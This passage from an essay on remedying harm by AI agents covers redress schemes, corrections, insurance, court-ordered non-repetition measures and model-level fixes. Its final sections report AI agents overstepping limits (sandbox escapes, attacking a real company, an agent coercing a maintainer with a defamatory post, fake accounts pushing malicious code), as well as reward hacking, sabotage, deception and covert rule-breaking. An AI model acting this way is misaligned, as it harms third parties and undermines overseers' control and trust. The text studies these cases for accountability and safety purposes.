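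The claims process can also harm victims. Under principle 10, states should try to keep victims of violence or trauma from being traumatized again in legal proceedings. At least seven people died by suicide in the Horizon scandal, according to Hyde, and some Robodebt victims also took their own lives. The Australian settlement now covers people close to them who became ill as a result. In October 2025 the British government announced redress for close family members of subpostmasters, Asian Trader reported.

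Compensation can also hurt people if it makes them lose their benefits. The Australian government is exempting Robodebt compensation from debt recovery and income tests and plans to exempt it from income tax, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

For the 10,000 applicants, the most useful service is probably correcting their records. The false evictions may now be in the files of credit agencies, employers and other landlords. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that corrects personal data must notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a reporting company usually has 30 days to check a disputed entry, but it has to notify past recipients only if the person asks and names them.

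The agent's log makes correcting the reports easier than it was in the older scandals, since it should list every report and recipient. The screening firm can send each landlord a correction, ask who else received the report, and contact those recipients too. Credit agencies need the correction in the format their systems use, or a clerk may file the letter and leave the score unchanged. Employers who withdrew an offer should get a signed letter that the applicant can also show to others.

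Police and court records are harder to correct because the company can't change them. If a landlord reported an applicant for fraud, the company can withdraw the accusation in writing, hand over evidence of the matching error and pay for a lawyer. When appeals by individual subpostmasters proved too slow, Parliament quashed their convictions by statute in 2024. By October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had identified 611 people in England and Wales whose convictions the Act had quashed. But the benefits department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters separately, and its review was still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Whoever corrects the records should first list every body that acted on the false information.

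Six months later, an auditor could check whether the corrections worked by picking 200 of the 10,000 applicants at random and, with their consent, ordering new reports on them. If 10 of those reports still show the false eviction, probably between about 270 and 900 of the 10,000 applicants have the same problem.

It is harder to tell whether people have recovered. The Dutch programme's aims include helping families get past the injustice, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to move on with their lives, the state secretary replied that there was no quantitative answer (Tweede Kamer). One of the newer compensation routes now has a satisfaction survey. A scheme for people harmed by an AI agent could do better by asking everyone the same few questions about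 housing, work, debt and health at the start and again a year later.

### Who should apologise

An apology should come from a named person with authority over the decision that allowed the harm. For the false evictions, that would be the head of the screening firm, who chose or accepted the crude matching rule. If the model had ignored an instruction to check addresses, the developer would also owe an apology. A joint statement would do little for the applicants if neither company said what it did wrong.

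An apology that the agent generates doesn't count, because principle 22 requires someone to accept responsibility. Whoever accepts it has to answer for the harm by paying, changing their conduct or facing sanctions, and an agent can do none of these. MJ Rathbun's apology also came from the same process as its attack on Shambaugh, and with different instructions the agent might as readily have defended the attack. An apology that a chief executive drafts with AI can count if they check the facts, sign it and answer questions about it.

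People also apologise for someone else's conduct. When the Australian government agreed to the second Robodebt settlement, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government's policies (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). She clearly acknowledged the wrong, and the blame was accurate, but the state that owed the money was the same under both governments. A company that blames an agent's conduct on a former manager or a supplier has the same problem.

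The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has given specific instructions for acknowledging harm. In July 1982 Guatemalan soldiers and their collaborators killed more than 250 people, mostly Maya Achí, in the village of Plan de Sánchez. In its 2004 judgment on reparations, the Court ordered the state to acknowledge its responsibility publicly in the village, with senior officials present, in Spanish and Achí, and to publicise the event in the media. The vice-president attended the ceremony in July 2005 and apologised. The Court also ordered free medical and psychological treatment, and awarded each surviving victim the same sum.

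The Court decided who had to speak at the event, where, in what language and to whom. No software failure is comparable to a massacre, but the same approach is useful here. The head of the screening firm should send each applicant a written admission in a language they read, and landlords should get the same admission.

### Reaching the people who saw the falsehood

A correction should appear in the same place as the false statement. The American Convention on Human Rights gives people injured by inaccurate statements in regulated media a right to reply through the same outlet. For a blog post like the one about Shambaugh, the correction should be at the original address, so that old links lead to it, and should stay there for as long as people are likely to look.

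Many readers will never return to the post, so someone has to contact them. Social networks can identify which accounts saw or shared a post. In 2020 Facebook began showing messages to people who had interacted with some of the false claims about Covid-19 that it had removed. A court or regulator could ask a platform to do the same for a defamatory post by an agent, without giving the victim the list of readers.

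A correction should be judged by the share of the original readers who see it. If 50,000 people saw the falsehood and 2,000 of them see the correction, it has reached 4 per cent of them, even if a million other people see it too. A wide correction can make things worse by telling strangers about an accusation they had never heard, so victims should decide whether they want one. Shambaugh wrote publicly about the attack on him, but an applicant with a false eviction on their record would probably prefer that only landlords and credit agencies see the correction.

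AI search assistants may also repeat the false story long after the post is gone. The party at fault should ask the main search and AI companies to correct it, then check the correction by asking their products ordinary questions about the victim, several times each because the answers vary.

### When the company cannot pay

All of this depends on a defendant that can pay. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its chatbots mostly talked and did not act as agents, but an agent's victims would be in the same position as these families if its developer went bankrupt.

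In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Under American bankruptcy law the buyer usually takes the business free of earlier claims. The proceeds go first to lenders with security over the company's assets and to the costs of the bankruptcy, and people with injury claims generally share what remains with the other unsecured creditors. If $10 million were left and claims came to $200 million, a family with a $2 million claim would get $100,000. Some families had also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. A claim against a solvent second defendant is often worth more than a claim in the bankruptcy.

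The sale affects the other forms of reparation too. The service will keep running under a new owner, so the bankruptcy court may be the last body that can attach safety conditions. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. Character.AI says it will transfer user data to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This exception protects minors' privacy, but their chats may also be the main evidence of what happened to the children who died, so someone has to keep a sealed copy.

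Taxpayers have funded the compensation in the Horizon case, and in June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, to make an interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

Compulsory insurance would get money to victims without a state bailout. In England, a victim can already claim directly from an insolvent company's insurer under a 2010 Act. Insurers also have an incentive to inspect what they cover, and could charge more for an agent that can make payments without approval. But the victim normally still has to show that the insured company was liable, and the policy may exclude the loss. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

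Insurers also have trouble covering faults that affect many deployers at once. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing €1 million of harm. If the accidents are unrelated, an insurer covering all of them can expect about €10 million of claims a year, and in most years the total will be between €4 million and €16 million. If all the deployers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still €10 million a year, but each year carries a 99 per cent chance of no claims and a 1 per cent chance of €1 billion in claims. Few insurers could pay that, so they would cap each policy at a level that a mass failure would quickly exhaust.

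A common fund, financed by a levy like the one behind Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, better protects people harmed by agents when the defendant is insolvent, and can pay for care as well as losses. Claimants need to prove only that an agent caused the harm, not who was at fault. The fund should vary the levy with risk and recover its payments from whoever was liable. It may still run short after one very large failure.

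Individual insurance and shared industry funding can be combined, as they are for nuclear power in the United States. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys about $500 million of insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. However, the Act also caps their liability, so if damages exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress for the rest. For AI, deployers could insure against ordinary accidents, while the developers of the most widely used models could cover the mass failures that insurers cannot.

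## How human rights courts order and supervise measures against repetition

A company can pay everyone its agent harmed and keep running the agent unchanged. To prevent further harm, someone has to order a change and check that it happened. Regional human rights courts have given states such orders for decades, and researchers have measured how often states comply.

### Detailed orders from the Inter-American Court

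Article 63(1) of the American Convention on Human Rights lets the Inter-American Court order a state to remedy the consequences of a violation. The Court reads this power broadly, and its judgments usually order several measures, which may include payments, an apology, an investigation and changes to laws or institutions. In Radilla Pacheco v. Mexico (2009), about a man who disappeared in 1974 after soldiers detained him, the Court ordered eleven measures. One was a reform of the Military Justice Code so that ordinary courts would try soldiers accused of violating human rights.

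The Court's most influential orders against repetition came the same year in González et al. v. Mexico, known as Cotton Field. Claudia Ivette González, Esmeralda Herrera Monreal and Laura Berenice Ramos Monárrez, aged 20, 15 and 17, disappeared in Ciudad Juárez in 2001. According to LSE's case summary, *Gonzalez, Monreal and Monarrez v Mexico*, officials told the families that the three were "probably with their boyfriends". Their bodies were found in a cotton field that November. Mexico admitted errors in the first stage of the investigation and acknowledged structural discrimination against women in the city.

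Mexico also argued that it had already acted, citing its new laws, programmes and offices. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found faults in several of these and ordered corrections.

| What Mexico already had | The fault | What the Court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| The Alba Protocol, a procedure for finding missing women in Ciudad Juárez | Authorities used it only for "high-risk" disappearances | Start every search at once, without preliminary inquiries |
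| A web page about missing women | It covered only some of them, and nobody had updated it since December 2006 | List every woman and girl missing in Chihuahua state since 1993, accept anonymous tips, and update the page constantly |
| A local register of missing women and a DNA database | Nothing showed that anyone had compared the data with records from the rest of the country | Keep databases of missing women nationwide, their relatives' DNA, and the DNA of unidentified bodies found in Chihuahua |

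Anyone can check most of these orders, for example by seeing whether the web page lists the missing women. The Court gave the state six months to publish the judgment and a year to hold a public ceremony, and required annual reports on the search programme for three years. *Formally Feminist State* notes that the Court also ordered training for officials on gender and human rights. Training is much harder to check, because a state can train every police officer and some may still send worried mothers home.

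The Court refused some requests, including one from the Inter-American Commission and the families' representatives for a comprehensive, long-term policy on violence against women. Mexico replied that it already had such a policy, and the Court did not decide whether it did. The Court accepted that the new laws and offices were a start, but it had no figures on whether they prevented murders or led to convictions. Neither side had supplied precise information on similar crimes between 2006 and 2009. Anyone who asks for a broad reform should therefore collect data on its results from the beginning, so that the court can judge whether it works.

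### Transformative reparation

In Cotton Field, restitution alone would have returned the families to a city where officials did not look for missing girls. The Court held that the reparations had to change this situation, so that their effect was "not only of restitution, but also of rectification", an approach lawyers call transformative reparation. It required measures that would identify and eliminate the causes of discrimination, and would restore the earlier situation only as far as this was compatible with the duty not to discriminate.

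One objection to such measures is that they let judges redesign a society because of three murders. The Court limited this risk by requiring every measure to relate directly to the violations it had found, and by accepting that it could not hold Mexico responsible merely for the context of the murders. Another objection is that governments may relabel services they owe everybody, such as competent policing, as reparation for a few. This objection is fair, but the families still needed the police to search properly.

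Transformative reparation matters for AI agents when the agent has reproduced an existing injustice. Suppose a tenant-screening agent has learned from landlords' past decisions and ranks applicants from an ethnic minority lower. Switching it off would return those applicants to the landlords whose decisions it learned from. A remedy modelled on Cotton Field would also have to address how the landlords decide, for instance by requiring written reasons for refusals and letting a regulator compare refusal rates. Restoring the earlier situation is enough if the agent merely confuses people who share a name, because that situation was tolerable. This was the case with the agent that caused 10,000 applicants to lose their flats.

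### General measures and pilot judgments in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights has traditionally ordered much less. It declares a violation, may award money ("just satisfaction"), and leaves the state to choose any other remedy. Under article 46 of the European Convention on Human Rights, states undertake to abide by final judgments, and the Committee of Ministers supervises whether they do. The Committee consists of the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, usually represented by their ambassadors. A state may have to take individual measures to help the applicant, such as granting a new trial, and general measures, which change law or practice to prevent similar violations.

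The European Court went further in Broniowski v. Poland in June 2004. After the Second World War, Poland's eastern border moved west, and people living beyond the Bug River had to leave their homes. Poland promised them compensation but had too little land to give. Jerzy Broniowski's family had received 2 per cent of what it was owed. Nearly 80,000 people were in a similar position, and 167 of them already had applications before the Court.

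In its first pilot judgment, the Court held that the violation came from a systemic problem, ordered Poland to honour the other claimants' rights or give them equivalent redress, and suspended the similar cases. Deciding those cases one at a time would have taken years without fixing the underlying problem. In 2005 Poland passed a law that paid claimants 20 per cent of the value of the lost property, and the Court later closed the suspended cases.

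The pilot judgment method would suit AI agents well, since one fault in a model can produce thousands of nearly identical claims. A court could decide one claim, order the developer to correct the fault and set up a compensation scheme, and suspend the rest. But the claimants whose cases are suspended risk getting no remedy if the order is not carried out. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights gave a pilot judgment against Ukraine for failing to carry out its own courts' decisions. Ukraine never created a working remedy, and in 2017 the Court struck out more than 12,000 waiting cases and left them to the Committee of Ministers. A court that suspends claims against an AI company should set a date on which they resume.

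The European Court now often says what kind of general measure it expects. The Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers* (2026) lists recent examples. After Georgian police fired projectiles at demonstrators and journalists, the Court wanted more detailed rules on using these weapons. In a case about a polluting foundry near homes in Salerno, it told Italy either to make the foundry safe for a residential area or to move it. The foundry order specifies the result but leaves the method open, which is sensible when the defendant knows the technology better than the judges.

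Within six months of a final judgment, the state must submit an action plan with a timetable, or an action report if it thinks it has already complied. If the state sends nothing, the Committee's secretariat sends a reminder and can propose a closer examination three months later. Complex or structural problems go into enhanced supervision, which involves debates at the Committee's quarterly human rights meetings.

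The Committee separates leading cases, which reveal a new problem and usually need general measures, from repetitive cases about the same problem. It closes a leading case only when the general measures appear adequate to prevent similar violations. Since 2017 it has closed a repetitive case once the applicant has received everything they are owed, even if the reform is unfinished, and it continues to supervise the reform under the leading case.

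### Kenya and the Ogiek

In 2009 the Kenyan forest service gave the Ogiek, an indigenous people of the Mau Forest, 30 days to leave. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found in 2017 that Kenya had violated their rights to land, culture and religion, among others. In its June 2022 reparations judgment, the court awarded the Ogiek KES 157.85 million, then about $1.3 million (African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2022). It also ordered Kenya to mark out Ogiek land and grant collective title to it, to publish the judgments within six months, and to set up a development fund and report on progress within a year.

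The order on non-repetition was much vaguer. It required Kenya to take "legislative, administrative and/or any other measures" to put the judgment into practice, without naming a law, an official or a date.

In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025), after a hearing in June 2025, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had not fully carried out any of the 2022 orders the Court examined. Kenya had filed its report almost two years late. It had not paid the money, granted the title or created the fund. It had not published the judgments either, which it blamed on a change of government. By then, a Kenyan NGO had published the orders in a national newspaper.

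Precise wording made Kenya's breach easy to prove, though it did not make Kenya comply. The Court needed only a couple of paragraphs to deal with the publication order, because the deadline had passed and nobody had published anything. On non-repetition, it had to consider task forces, an inter-ministerial committee and a general commitment to act before concluding that Kenya's account was not specific enough. The Ogiek said they had learned of the committee from a Facebook post. They also described armed guards burning houses and evicting more than 700 people in November 2023, after the reparations judgment.

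The African Court has little power to force compliance. It can issue further orders, as it did in December 2025, and name states that have not complied in its annual report to the African Union's Assembly.

### How long states take to comply

Earlier studies mostly counted how many orders states had obeyed by a certain date. Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, point out that such a count treats a state that has ignored an order for fifteen years the same as one that received it last month. By the end of 2010, states had fully complied with 30 per cent of the 930 measures ordered since 1989. Excluding measures from the last three years raises the rate to 41 per cent.

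A team at the University of Notre Dame studied all 238 cases the Inter-American Court had decided by the end of 2018. These cases included 1,782 measures, and the team recorded each measure once for every year it remained open, which produced 13,327 yearly records. The team then estimated the probability that a state would comply with a measure in a given year. The expected time to compliance is one divided by that probability.

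Suppose a court orders the same reform in three countries. One complies in the eighth year, another has not complied after eight years, and the third has not complied after two. That is one case of compliance in 8 + 8 + 2 = 18 years of waiting, or a probability of about 5.6 per cent a year, so the expected time is 18 years. Averaging only the completed reforms would give eight years and ignore the two countries that have not complied.

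For measures ordered by the Inter-American Court, the probability of full compliance was about 9 per cent a year, which gives an expected time to compliance of about 11 years (1 ÷ 0.09). At a steady 9 per cent, about 35 of every 100 measures would still be open after 11 years (0.91^11 ≈ 0.35). In practice, the rate peaks at about 18 per cent in the third year and falls to about 8 per cent after a decade, so a state that has not acted early may never comply.

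The averages also hide large differences between the kinds of measure.

| Measure | Expected years to first sign of compliance | Expected years to full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal costs | 5 | 6 |
| Compensation | 5 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 6 | 7 |
| Restitution | 10 | 13 |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | 15 | 24 |
| Rehabilitation | 20 | 38 |
| Investigation and prosecution | 25 | 80 |

The Inter-American Court made its first reparation orders in 1989, so no one has yet waited 80 years for compliance with one. The three longest times are too uncertain to use as forecasts, and mean only that full compliance is unlikely within any reasonable period. The dates are also those on which the Court declared compliance, about 11 months after the state had actually complied, according to *Effect of Supervision Hearings on Compliance with Reparation Measures* (Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa,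 2020).

The older studies found the same pattern. In González-Salzberg's count of 330 measures, compliance was between 63 and 80 per cent for compensation, publication and public acknowledgement, but between 3 and 31 per cent for prosecutions and changes to legislation. In Courtney Hillebrecht's 2014 book, which covered 359 measures and is cited by Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, compliance was above 50 per cent for symbolic measures and 14 per cent for retrials and non-repetition.

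One likely reason is that a finance ministry can pay compensation alone, whereas a guarantee of non-repetition may need a parliament, several ministries and thousands of police officers. The Court has also been ordering more of the difficult measures. Its backlog grew from 121 open measures in 2001 to 1,229 in 2018, and the share that were monetary fell from 48 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent.

European states also pay more readily than they reform, although the figures are not directly comparable. According to the Council of Europe, states made 599 payments on time in 2025 and 232 late. The Committee closed 194 leading cases, up from 161 in 2024. Of the 194, 85 had been open for more than five years. At the end of 2025, 1,162 leading cases were still open, 526 of them for more than five years. These figures exclude Russia, which stopped cooperating in 2022 and had another 251 leading cases.

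The Notre Dame method gives a rough estimate of how quickly the European system closes cases. In 2025 the Committee closed 194 of the 1,356 leading cases open at some point in the year, or 14 per cent, which suggests an expected time to closure of about seven years. Under enhanced supervision it closed 27 of 388, or 7 per cent, which suggests 14 years. The 2024 figures, 15 of 360, give 24 years, so a single year's figures for these difficult cases are not very reliable.

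### Whether hearings help

The Inter-American Court can summon a state to a hearing to explain what it has done to comply with the court's orders. Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa examined 169 of these hearings between 2007 and 2018, matching each to the measures it covered. The probability that a state would fully comply within the year was 10 per cent without a hearing and 14 per cent with one. Hearings had no visible effect on partial compliance.

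If the probability then returns to 10 per cent, one hearing brings full compliance forward by only about five months on average (0.04 × 10 years). Public hearings appeared to work better, with the probability rising from 8 per cent to 22 per cent a year later, but there were only 13 of them and one case strongly influenced the result. The Court may also choose to hold hearings when a state is already about to act. The researchers adjusted for the type of measure, its age, the country and the case, but could not rule this out entirely.

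Hearings on a single case were more effective than joint hearings, which covered several. The probability of full compliance was 15 per cent after a private hearing on one case and about 32 per cent after a public one, while joint hearings made no detectable difference. A government facing several cases at once can talk about its general progress, which is harder when the hearing covers only one. Most hearings held in the countries themselves were joint, which may be why they seemed less effective than hearings at the Court.

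### What partial compliance is worth

Defenders of the courts can reply that full compliance is the wrong measure. If a state has rewritten its police manuals but convicted nobody, its case stays open, yet its police may treat the next family better. The Council of Europe stresses that pending cases are not the same as unexecuted ones, since many states are partway through long reforms. Counting measures also gives publishing a judgment the same weight as rewriting a criminal code, which may protect millions of people.

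Mexico after Cotton Field supports this argument up to a point. *Formally Feminist State* calls the judgment's impact on Mexican law and criminal justice "far-reaching" but contested. In 2012 Mexico made femicide, the killing of a woman because of her gender, a separate federal crime. But more women were killed there in 2019 than in 2009. Drug violence also rose over that period, so the increase does not prove that the reforms failed, but the new laws alone are weak evidence that the reforms worked.

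States can also use partial compliance to avoid carrying out the rest of an order. Kenya told the African Court that it had recognised the Ogiek by counting them separately in its 2019 census. The Court replied that it had ordered more than nominal recognition. The Inter-American data are more encouraging, because states that had partly complied with a measure were more likely to complete it in any given year (about 14 per cent against 8 per cent, without a hearing), though some of those measures were probably easier.

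The fairest approach is to credit each step toward compliance but keep the case open until the results are known. If a screening firm corrects its agent in one country but not another, applicants in the first country are better off, and the order still applies in the second.

### Wording an order about an AI agent

A company may withdraw an AI model long before a court finishes supervising the measures it ordered. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. If a company had the Inter-American average chance of full compliance, 9 per cent a year, its chance of fully complying in that time would be about 4 per cent. Even the six months that European states have to submit an action plan is longer than GPT-4.5 was available through the API.

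Companies may be able to comply with orders against repetition faster than states do, because a firm can narrow an agent's permissions in an afternoon, whereas a government may need a new law. A civil court can also fine a company that disobeys. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, has no equally effective sanction. In 2025 it discussed Türkiye's detention of the activist Osman Kavala at every meeting without securing his release. Unlike a state, however, a company can escape an order by retiring the model it names and releasing a successor with the same fault.

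For the firm whose agent confused applicants with other people, a court could order the following:

1. Within 14 days, the firm stops sending landlords any eviction record unless the full name, full date of birth and a previous address all match.
2. The managing director reports to the court after 30 days and then monthly, listing every false match the firm has found.
3. The order applies to any system that screens tenants for the firm, whichever model it uses.
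4. The case closes when an independent tester has put 3,000 invented applicants through the system without a false match and six months have passed without a confirmed complaint.

The first item specifies an act that somebody can check, as the Cotton Field orders mostly did. An order to "take all necessary measures" would invite an answer like Kenya's. But a specific order can become outdated, so the court should let the firm replace the matching rule if it shows that another method passes the same test, much as Italy could clean up the foundry or move it.

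The managing director is responsible because divided responsibility makes delay easy. Mexico set up a federal special prosecutor's office in Ciudad Juárez in 2004 and replaced it in 2006 and again in 2008, and the country's human rights commission found no significant progress in the first office's final report. Everyone whose help is necessary should still attend the hearings. Inter-American hearings with several state agencies did slightly better than the others, at 15 per cent against 12, though the researchers could not always tell who had attended. The screening firm's hearing might therefore need the model's developer too.

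The first hearing should take place within weeks and concern only this firm. It should normally be public, except for details that would help someone attack the system. A written report would be enough for one misdirected deposit.

If the test for closing the case finds no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n. With 300 invented applicants, that limit would be 1 per cent, so a firm that screens 100,000 people like them each year could still wrongly attribute someone else's eviction to 1,000 of them. With 3,000 applicants, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent, or 100 people. Each invented applicant should share a name and year of birth with somebody who has been evicted, because the agent made its errors with people like that. The tester should mix them with ordinary requests so that the system cannot treat them differently.

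The court should order payments to victims separately, as effectively happens in Europe. Otherwise a few applicants who can't be found could keep the whole case open, or the firm could argue that paying everyone had settled the matter. If the firm changes its model or its matching method within, say, two years of the case closing, it should have to rerun the test and send the court the result.

Supervision also requires staff to read the reports. The Council of Europe attributes its higher number of closures in 2025 partly to extra staff in the department that supervises judgments. Few civil courts have anyone who could check a screening agent's logs, so the order should make the firm pay for a tester the court chooses.

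## Preventing a repeat by changing the model and its permissions

The tenant-screening firm could fix its agent by tightening a matching rule. Often there is no such rule to tighten, because the harmful behaviour comes from the model itself. A court or regulator can then choose from five main measures, which differ mostly in how widely they apply. Narrowing permissions affects one deployer's agent, while withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it.

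| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the agent's permissions | The agent can no longer take the harmful action | The tendency, which other deployers' agents share | Attempt the forbidden action with the agent's own credentials |
| Require human approval for irreversible actions | Mistakes that a person can spot in time | Mistakes that look normal to the person approving | Plant bad requests in the queue and count the approvals |
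| Change the training that rewarded the behaviour | One cause of the behaviour in future models | Other causes, and models already in use | Inspect the training tasks and how the developer scores them |
| Retrain the model against the behaviour | The behaviour in situations like those in training | Situations nobody thought to include | Test the old and new versions on scenarios the developer has not seen |
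| Withdraw the model | Every use that the developer hosts | Downloaded copies and successor models | Request the model from outside, and inspect the developer's internal use |

### Permissions and approval

For the letting agency whose AI agent sent a tenant's €1,800 to a stranger, the narrowest measure is to remove the agent's permission to edit bank details. The agent then could not redirect a deposit even if it treated a fraudulent email as genuine. This change does not require knowing why the model accepted the original email, but the same model would still accept fraudulent emails at every other agency that uses it.

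Instructing a model is a weaker safeguard than restricting its permissions, though instructions can still help a lot. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during security exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of data on a practice network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

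When Anthropic replayed moments from that incident, the model kept engaging with the real company in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a banner that said access was not permitted cut this to about 23 per cent, and a blunter note in the instructions cut it to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If so, the true rate with the blunter note could be as high as about 6 per cent.

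Permissions can fail too, as the open connection did, so they need testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions of the setup, which may be wrong.

A developer can also sell one model with two sets of permissions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. Safeguards like these also block legitimate work, so companies have a reason to loosen them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, according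 to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If the safeguards were part of a remedy, though, the company should have to show an outside party that the new ones are as robust before loosening them.

Human approval suits irreversible actions. It would probably have stopped MJ Rathbun's post, which Anthropic (2026) describes as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into accepting the code. But approval works only if the person is paying attention. If an agent asks for 300 approvals a day and one request in 3,000 is harmful, a harmful request turns up about every ten days. By then the person has approved thousands of good ones and is probably clicking out of habit. If the agent must ask only about irreversible actions, perhaps ten a day, the person has time to read each request.

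Even specialists sometimes approve things they should have stopped. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. An agent may also pressure the person approving its actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates models. The person approving should therefore confirm important facts independently. At the letting agency, that means ringing the tenant on the number already on file.

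An auditor can measure how well approval works by planting harmless imitations of bad requests. If the staff reject 57 out of 60, they probably catch about 86 to 98 per cent of similar requests.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many practice tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task together with its scoring is called an environment. If a model can get a high score by cheating, for example by tampering with the test that marks its code, training rewards the cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

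A model that learns to cheat on training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that it knew to be open to cheating, then put this model and eight ordinary ones through a simplified simulation of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The specially trained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, and none of the others did. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, sabotage and deception rose sharply when a model learned to cheat, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

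These experiments show that rewarding a model for cheating can cause serious misbehaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for what it calls biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes and did not become more common as training went on.

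In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward intended to encourage honesty. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems, and fixed these before using the environments again. Developers can also reword the task. In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating but had the prompts ask for the cheat. The model did not learn to hack, probably because it learned to do what the prompt asked rather than to cheat uninvited.

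Changes to a model and its permissions are the hardest measures for an outsider to check because they happen inside the company. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. A court could order similar access and have the investigator draw training tasks at random, so that the company cannot choose which ones to show.

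### Whether retraining removes a behaviour

Claude Mythos 5 was tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the agent. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Pogorelec reports that the figure for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was 3.1 per cent. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so these figures alone can't show what retraining achieved.

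Anthropic has run a more direct comparison, using training environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and only giving up earns a reward. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and one without. It released the one without because employees found it more usable and alignment tests showed only a small difference. After the incidents, the company resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a larger set of these environments. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The median was 6 at the checkpoint, 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 2 for the new version.

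This is fairly good evidence that retraining reduces the behaviour, because both versions started from the same point. Retraining did not remove the behaviour, since the new version's mean score was still about 2.8. Anthropic now says that leaving those environments out was a mistake.

Anthropic also tested three successive models in simulations based on the real incidents.

| Result in simulation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
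|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a severely harmful action in a security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Mean biased reasoning score (1 is best) | about 4 | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

Mythos 5.1 made no attempt to leave the sandbox, but it still took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. The newer models did harm in those exercises only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Anthropic's testing software was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Elsewhere, however, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its environment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

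Retraining can hide a problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was effective. For a victim of an agent, a developer's conversations with the retrained model are therefore weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

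In the other experiment, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations that differed from the training. But the model's reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested. The researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

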